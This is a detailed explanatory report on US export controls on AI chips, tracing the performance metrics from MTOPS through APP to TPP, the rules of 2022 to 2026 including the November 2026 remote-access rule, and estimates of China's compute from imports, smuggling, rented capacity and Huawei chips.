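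Experts had largely given up on MTOPS by then. In 2001 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommended dropping it, as GAO had. But in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements.

### Adjusted peak performance

Wassenaar's members agreed on a replacement for composite theoretical performance (CTP) in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that CTP treated cheap, mass-produced processors the same as vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once. Vector machines were better at some of the calculations that mattered most to weapons laboratories. CTP also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips performed for sound and video, and so overstated those chips' value for scientific work by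 up to a factor of two.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 binary digits:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak speed of each processor, in trillions of these operations per second. W is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, that roughly reflects how the two types compared on a range of real tasks. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The new limit was 0.75 WT, which allowed about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for a machine with ordinary processors. An ordinary processor that completed four operations per cycle at three billion cycles per second counted as 0.0036 WT, so one machine could contain up to 208 of them.

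Officials had considered other measures, including the number of processors and the speed of memory and connections, but these were hard to define or required manufacturers to disclose even more confidential data. APP was easier to calculate, but its formula leaves out computers joined by local networks or by software, and so excludes most home-made clusters. BIS acknowledged that Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers and set the limit partly with them in mind. The new measure thus aimed to keep control of specialised machines after officials had stopped trying to control the rest.

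APP also gives a score of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, however fast it is with shorter ones. That made sense for nuclear simulation but would have been a serious gap for AI, which relies mostly on short numbers. The current American rules on AI chips use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP).

By 2006 the limits affected very little trade. BIS expected the change to cut licence applications for high-performance computers by about 90%, or six applications, over the next six months. The new limit also became outdated. According to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2009 to raise it, and the President sent Congress the required justification in February 2011, about 14 months later.

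## How the current controls on AI chips work

In October 2022 the United States returned to limits on computing speed, this time aimed at AI chips and at China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, BIS wanted to keep China from developing or making advanced chips, the equipment that produces them, advanced computers and supercomputers. Washington imposed these rules alone, whereas CoCom's members had agreed on their lists together. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained the reasoning shortly before. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

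BIS has changed the rules nearly every year since. The rules now target finished chips, the equipment and memory that a country needs to make its own, and the use of chips over the internet from another country.

### How officials score a chip

Adjusted peak performance, the measure of 2006, leaves out the short numbers on which AI mostly relies, so BIS scores AI chips by total processing performance (TPP):

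TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. If a chip can handle numbers of several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Because the formula multiplies operations per second by bit length, the choice of precision usually makes little difference. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones, and either figure gives a TPP of 4,992. The table applies the formula to manufacturers' published specifications.

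| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. The H100 is slightly smaller and much faster, so its density is higher, at 19.4.

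### Chips redesigned to pass

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on what became the TPP scale and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 scored just above the first threshold and exactly met the second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which scored more than three times the TPP threshold but fell outside the rule because of its slower links.

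Slow links between chips reduce performance most when thousands of chips train one model together. Programmers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips communicate less. They have no similar remedy for slow arithmetic, so the arithmetic speed that the rule had left to Chinese buyers was more valuable than the link speed it had restricted.

BIS responded in October 2023. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that link speed would no longer decide whether a chip was restricted, and Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the new thresholds. A chip falls into the main controlled category if it has:

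- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

A second category catches somewhat weaker chips, with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Without the density test, designers could easily avoid the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. A designer could cut the A100 into two halves, each with a TPP of 2,496, and mount them side by side. Each half would be far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 6.0, so the main category would cover it.

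To stay under both limits, a designer has to reduce a chip's computing power and use more silicon for each unit of it. Nvidia's H20 has the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 but only 15% of its TPP. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit. Each unit of computing therefore takes more than six times as much silicon as in an H100, which makes this an expensive way to comply.

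However, neither test measured memory. To produce each word of an answer, a language model's chips have to read its weights from memory. An H100 could read 70 gigabytes of weights at most 48 times per second and an H20 at most 57 times, because the H20's memory is faster. Serving many users at once shifts the advantage back to the H100, since each reading of the weights then involves much more arithmetic. Still, the H20 was a far better chip for inference than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July the company said officials had promised to grant the licences.

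### Equipment, memory and contract manufacturers

A ban on finished chips gives buyers a reason to make their own, so the rules also cover chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the 2022 equipment controls. According to Mondaq, BIS added machines for making certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had recently adopted.

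Much of this equipment comes from outside the United States. A foreign-made product normally falls under American export rules if at least 25% of its content is American, or 10% for countries under sanctions, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains. The foreign direct product rule can also cover a product with no American content if its maker relied directly on certain American technology, software or equipment.

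The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published that December, extended the controls further. Many chipmaking machines now fall under US export rules if they contain a single American chip, and exporters must presume that every machine contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rule affects virtually every piece of chipmaking equipment in the world. The licence requirements are narrower. A specified group of machines needs a licence for China as a whole, while nearly all the others need one only if the customer is a listed company that makes advanced chips or is about to. The bureau also exempted companies from some allied countries.

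The December 2024 rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* explains that both training and inference at scale depend on it. A Chinese company that designs a good processor and finds a factory to make it still needs this memory. Two of the three main makers are South Korean, so the control would have achieved little without the foreign direct product rule. On the same day, BIS added 140 entities to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for American goods.

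A few foreign companies that own chip factories in China used to be able to import American equipment for them without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that privilege in August 2025, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). BIS said it intended to license what the owners needed to keep existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

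A Chinese designer could instead send its plans to a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, and hide what the chip was for. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) shifted the burden of proof from the government to foundries and packaging companies, which must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, for instance because the bureau has approved the designer.

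Penalties are also much heavier than the token fine on Toshiba Machine in the 1980s. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines to a listed Chinese company through South Korea. That was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows.

### The quota that BIS never enforced

By January 2025 the Biden administration wanted to control where AI chips went worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered chips and the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights.

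Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the 22 countries in "group D:5", which are under an American arms embargo and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Every other country was in the middle tier, where a quota limited imports to 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Buyers could also seek exceptions and authorisations.

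In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS also warned at the time about the use of American chips to train or run Chinese AI models, and said that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules. The replacement took another 18 months, and the old rule remained in the regulations.

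That caused confusion about an older and more important requirement. Since November 2023, the need for a licence has depended on the buyer's home country as well as the chips' destination, so shipments to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia need one too. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into a new section for the most powerful chips, and exporters began asking whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing it along with the rest of the rule. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement was still being enforced.

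### Conditional sales of the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial, but now reviews them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and its limits are just above the specifications of the MI325X, the more powerful of the two. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

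The chips still need a licence, and applicants must meet a long list of conditions:

- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The total TPP of that product sent to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, inside the United States.
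- Neither the buyer nor anyone using the chips remotely may be a military or intelligence user, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China and Russia.
- A cloud company that buys the chips must not pass on weights trained on them to anyone outside the disclosed users without permission.

Together, the first two conditions remove the incentive to design another chip like the H800. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its export cap, which is half of American sales, would be zero. The cap is still generous. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, ten times the number of H100s that a middle-tier country could have imported under the Diffusion Rule's quota.

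The new policy applied only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same H200s for a data centre abroad still faced a presumption of denial, though it could rent chips there from someone else.

### Renting instead of importing

Export rules developed around goods that cross borders, but a customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia remotely. The Japanese firm TIMEWELL traces the problem to a 2009 written answer in which BIS held that providing computing capacity is not subject to its rules. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but TIMEWELL reports that it stalled in the Senate.

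BIS had meanwhile relied on warnings. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* quotes guidance that treated a cloud company as suspicious if it could not confirm that its users were not Chinese firms. The guidance also told exporters to check whether a data centre could supply more than 10 megawatts to AI chips. Ten megawatts would run roughly 8,000 H100s at the power draw of Amazon's cluster, which is about 1.25 kilowatts per H100 excluding cooling.

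The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, on 16 November, as Trump set off for a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), and it appeared amid a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was a partner of Nvidia. The rule took effect on 19 November, but because it is interim, BIS can still amend it after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

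Its main provision turns remote access back into a question of where chips go. As National Law Review (2026) explains, anyone who exports or transfers a covered chip needs a licence if they know it is bound for a data centre that gives companies from Macau or the 22 embargoed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever it operates. In H100s, the limit is

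12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* says about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips", which matches the B200, since 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 is 333. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term that the rule uses for AI.)

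This limit restricts training more than inference. At 30% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 2.8 years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that went into GPT-4. But if one copy of a trained model occupies three dozen chips, the same machines could run about 20 copies. They would draw less than one megawatt, a tenth of the level in the earlier guidance. Nobody can identify a customer of that size from the building or its power supply, so the rule depends on the data centre's records.

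#### Counting and checking the customers

Splitting work between sites doesn't necessarily avoid the limit. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that capacity is counted across "linked data centres", which include sites that share work over digital connections. Three sites sharing a training run would therefore be counted together. Separate copies of a finished model can run without such a link, so a company could probably rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected data centres for inference. Lawyers' summaries of the rule don't make clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together.

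The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a data centre serves a company in a third country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese firm. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble on this point and expects it to require closer checks on customers. Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre screens its users, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use.

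An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network, if the exporter files details with BIS. The definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Big Chinese retailers and social media companies may benefit, but they will have to keep their recommendation work separate from their chatbots.

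#### Chips already installed

Chips already abroad are harder to control, because BIS cannot stop an export that has already happened. The rule requires permission for a later change of use. Data centres that were already giving Chinese companies significant amounts of computing power before publication have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". This threat is much weaker for operators who are content with the chips they have than for those who need Nvidia's next generation. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't explain what happens to an operator who applies but gets no licence in time, or how BIS will judge applications, which it promises to review case by case.

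BIS also claimed that part of this was not new. The November 2023 rule covers chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. According to the preamble, that has always included chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing, and firms that took a narrower view should report themselves. TIMEWELL had written that the reported arrangements in third countries were legal. In its May guidance, BIS had told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using their chips until further notice. That guidance is consistent with the new reading but gave little warning of it.

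#### Further countries

Exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips there will end up in China. The Legal 500 counts about 45 countries with such a requirement, up from about 40. In the five new countries, however, sales to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

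The rules are looser for the United Arab Emirates. BIS will presume approval for most applications, and since July 2026 the Emirati government and certain companies have been able to receive AI chips without a licence. These exemptions do not override the new control on data centres.

The rule also tightened the checks on foundries. It removed two ways of showing that an advanced chip is not an AI chip when the designer comes from one of the riskier countries. Designers from outside a group of close allies and Taiwan now need BIS's individual approval before a foundry can ship their advanced AI chips without a licence. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for companies in Israel, which is not in that group. The rule also repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and control on model weights.

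### China's response

China protested the next day. Its Commerce Ministry said that the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

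China's most obvious means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips and military electronics. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls, then suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but the Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The new date falls three weeks before the deadline for existing data centres, so China can reconsider once it has some idea of how strictly BIS is applying the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Hindustan Times that China was "having some patience" but had many options.

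### Fixed and moving limits

In the 1990s, officials raised the MTOPS limit whenever ordinary computers caught up with it. The main TPP limit has stayed at 4,800 since October 2022. Nvidia's best chip then, the newly launched H100, scored about 3.3 times the limit, and the B200 scores 7.5 times the limit. If officials want the largest possible lead, as Sullivan did, they have no reason to raise a limit just because the leading chips exceed it by more than before.

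Ordinary products have begun to reach the performance limit, as they did under earlier controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300. The 2022 rule did not cover it because it lacked fast links to other chips, but the 2023 rule dropped that condition and so restricted its sale to China. Nvidia then released a slightly slower version that stayed under the limit.

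The licensing policy has changed. In January 2026, BIS kept the control threshold at 4,800 and added a second at 21,000, below which it may approve licences for China. In the 1990s, a computer that fell below a raised limit could usually be sold to a civilian buyer without an application. An H200 still needs a licence, a laboratory test and a list of users, and BIS can reject the next application. The cap on each product, set at half of its American sales, has no counterpart in the MTOPS rules. It rises automatically as Americans buy more, so officials need not revise it, but it sets no absolute limit on quantity.

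The remote-access rule also covers the clusters that undermined the earlier limits, because BIS now adds up the chips that a customer can use together. But the limit is fixed at 12 million TPP, so fewer chips will be needed to reach it as chips improve. If TPP per chip doubled every two years from the B200's level, about ten chips would reach the limit after a decade. BIS would then have to raise the limit or examine the customers of almost every small data centre, much as it once had to inspect hundreds of outdated computers.

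Sullivan's aim may not outlast his rules either. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might be allowed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A sale in late 2028 or 2029 would come about four years after the chips first shipped in quantity. At recent rates of improvement, the newest chips would offer four to five times as much computing per dollar by then. The United States would be keeping a lead of a couple of generations, which Sullivan said was no longer enough.

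## What the chip controls have and have not held back

Chinese AI developers import chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent capacity abroad and use chips designed in China. Both the amount each route supplies and the total are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the total. One analyst added up chips and access to foreign clouds and reached the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100s. A colleague who hadn't seen that number estimated the demand from AI work and reached 2.8 million, but warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

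The official Chinese figure is lower, at 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) of 16-bit AI capacity in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). A count of domestic data centres would leave out capacity rented abroad, and owners may not have declared smuggled chips.

By any of these figures, China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips it makes itself.

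### Legal imports and the stock in Hong Kong

Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before Washington required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The H20 has so little computing power that all of these chips together were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. Washington relented that July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

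Sales of the H200 have also stalled. American officials approved sales to ten large Chinese firms in May 2026, according to Forkast, but the firms then had to wait for clearance from Chinese regulators. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and a July report suggested that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in all.

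An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong would supply nearly three times as much computing power as all the H20s. No company has confirmed the size of that stock. If the figure is right, Chinese policy kept more computing power out of the country in 2026 than most American seizures could have. Meanwhile, Chinese firms have ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

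### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power in the country. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of it.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or are unaccounted for, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, so it counts four smuggled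 chips for each one detected. At a detection rate of 10% it would count ten, and at 80% slightly more than one. The assumption draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied an estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The combined figure comes from averaging the two sets of simulations.

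Other estimates look similar but are not independent. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington security think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI based its model of the dealers on that work, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. An error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers could therefore affect all three estimates.

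Trade statistics provide a more independent check on smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power in the largest American smuggling case. This gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' customs records can differ for innocent reasons.

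### Capacity rented abroad

Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei should add about 0.9 million in 2026, for a total of 2.8 million. If rented capacity is a quarter of all China's compute, it equals a third of the rest, or a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. This is only a rough guide because it leaves out other purchases in 2026.

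The upper limit is much higher, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Chinese customers certainly use only part of this, but cloud companies don't publish how much. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know either unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The American rule of 16 November 2026 should produce better information about the larger customers, and may also make both of the Institute for Progress's forecasts too high.

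Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Even if he is right, that alone is not evidence of smuggling, because the companies may have rented the chips in another country, which was generally legal.

### Huawei's chips and the memory they lack

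Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, it has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of new AI computing power, measured by rated speed, partly because official Nvidia exports paused. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is close, at 800,000, and it expects 1.5 million in 2026.

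Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips therefore amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% on the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

SMIC, China's leading foundry, now makes most of Huawei's chips. It cannot buy EUV lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin generation. SMIC also loses many chips to defects. Huawei reduced each of the two processor dies in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably to limit these losses.

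Memory limits output even more than SMIC does. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production for 2026 from the memory it could obtain.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
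| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026. The split between chips is uncertain, but the median estimate of the total matches the 1.5 million that Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chip may therefore be reasonable value for inference, which often depends on memory bandwidth. Huawei also connects up to 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but this takes more electricity. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds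 about 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas Amazon's H100 cluster needed about 1.25.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and its output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. The consultancy Futurum, in *Escape Velocity*, expects China to stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because China could meet its own demand with slower chips. But Futurum's evidence is less solid, because it puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $4.73 billion for the last quarter of 2025, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a figure of $7.5 billion for all of 2025.

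### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

Reselling a controlled chip is legal inside China, so American enforcement depends on finding the people who supply the chips from abroad. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Commerce also claimed that penalties across all export cases had risen 18-fold from the Biden years.

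In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Defendants have admitted to much smaller quantities. For example, Epoch AI draws on a plea deal for its figure of 1,776 H100s supplied by a company called Hao Global.

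Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, accounts for the second-largest alleged diversion. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors could be in China, in storage or somewhere else, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed and Supermicro together make up nearly 90% of the alleged diversions that Epoch AI counted.

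According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed the next month. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list that June. The New York Times has since reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

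Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce also listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent Megaspeed money. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, and the government has announced no charges against it.

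Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports about his connection to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Nvidia reinstated Huang on the day of the listing. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that President Trump had pressed for his return and said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump also said Nvidia should continue its internal review of export compliance, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). Nvidia's board has created a committee on national security and export controls and is hiring a chief compliance officer, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO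 after board review*.

Officials had identified Megaspeed two years before they listed it, so detection was not the main problem here. Democrats in the House of Representatives are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the delay. Trade policy may also have contributed. The Commerce Department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) mentions an earlier report that Washington had held off listing DeepSeek and CXMT.

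Experts disagree on whether Megaspeed's listing will have much effect. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, points out that Commerce left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. This matters because Nvidia's chips mostly come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial. On that reading, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

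### Short of chips, but only months behind

Chinese developers have complained about the controls for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. More recently, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions because it was running out of server capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, though Huawei has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells alternatives to the restricted chips.

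Prices suggest that the shortage is real. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. A server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Epoch AI gives a price of $40,000 for a B300, a Blackwell chip, so eight would cost $320,000. The rest of the server and the worldwide memory shortage explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

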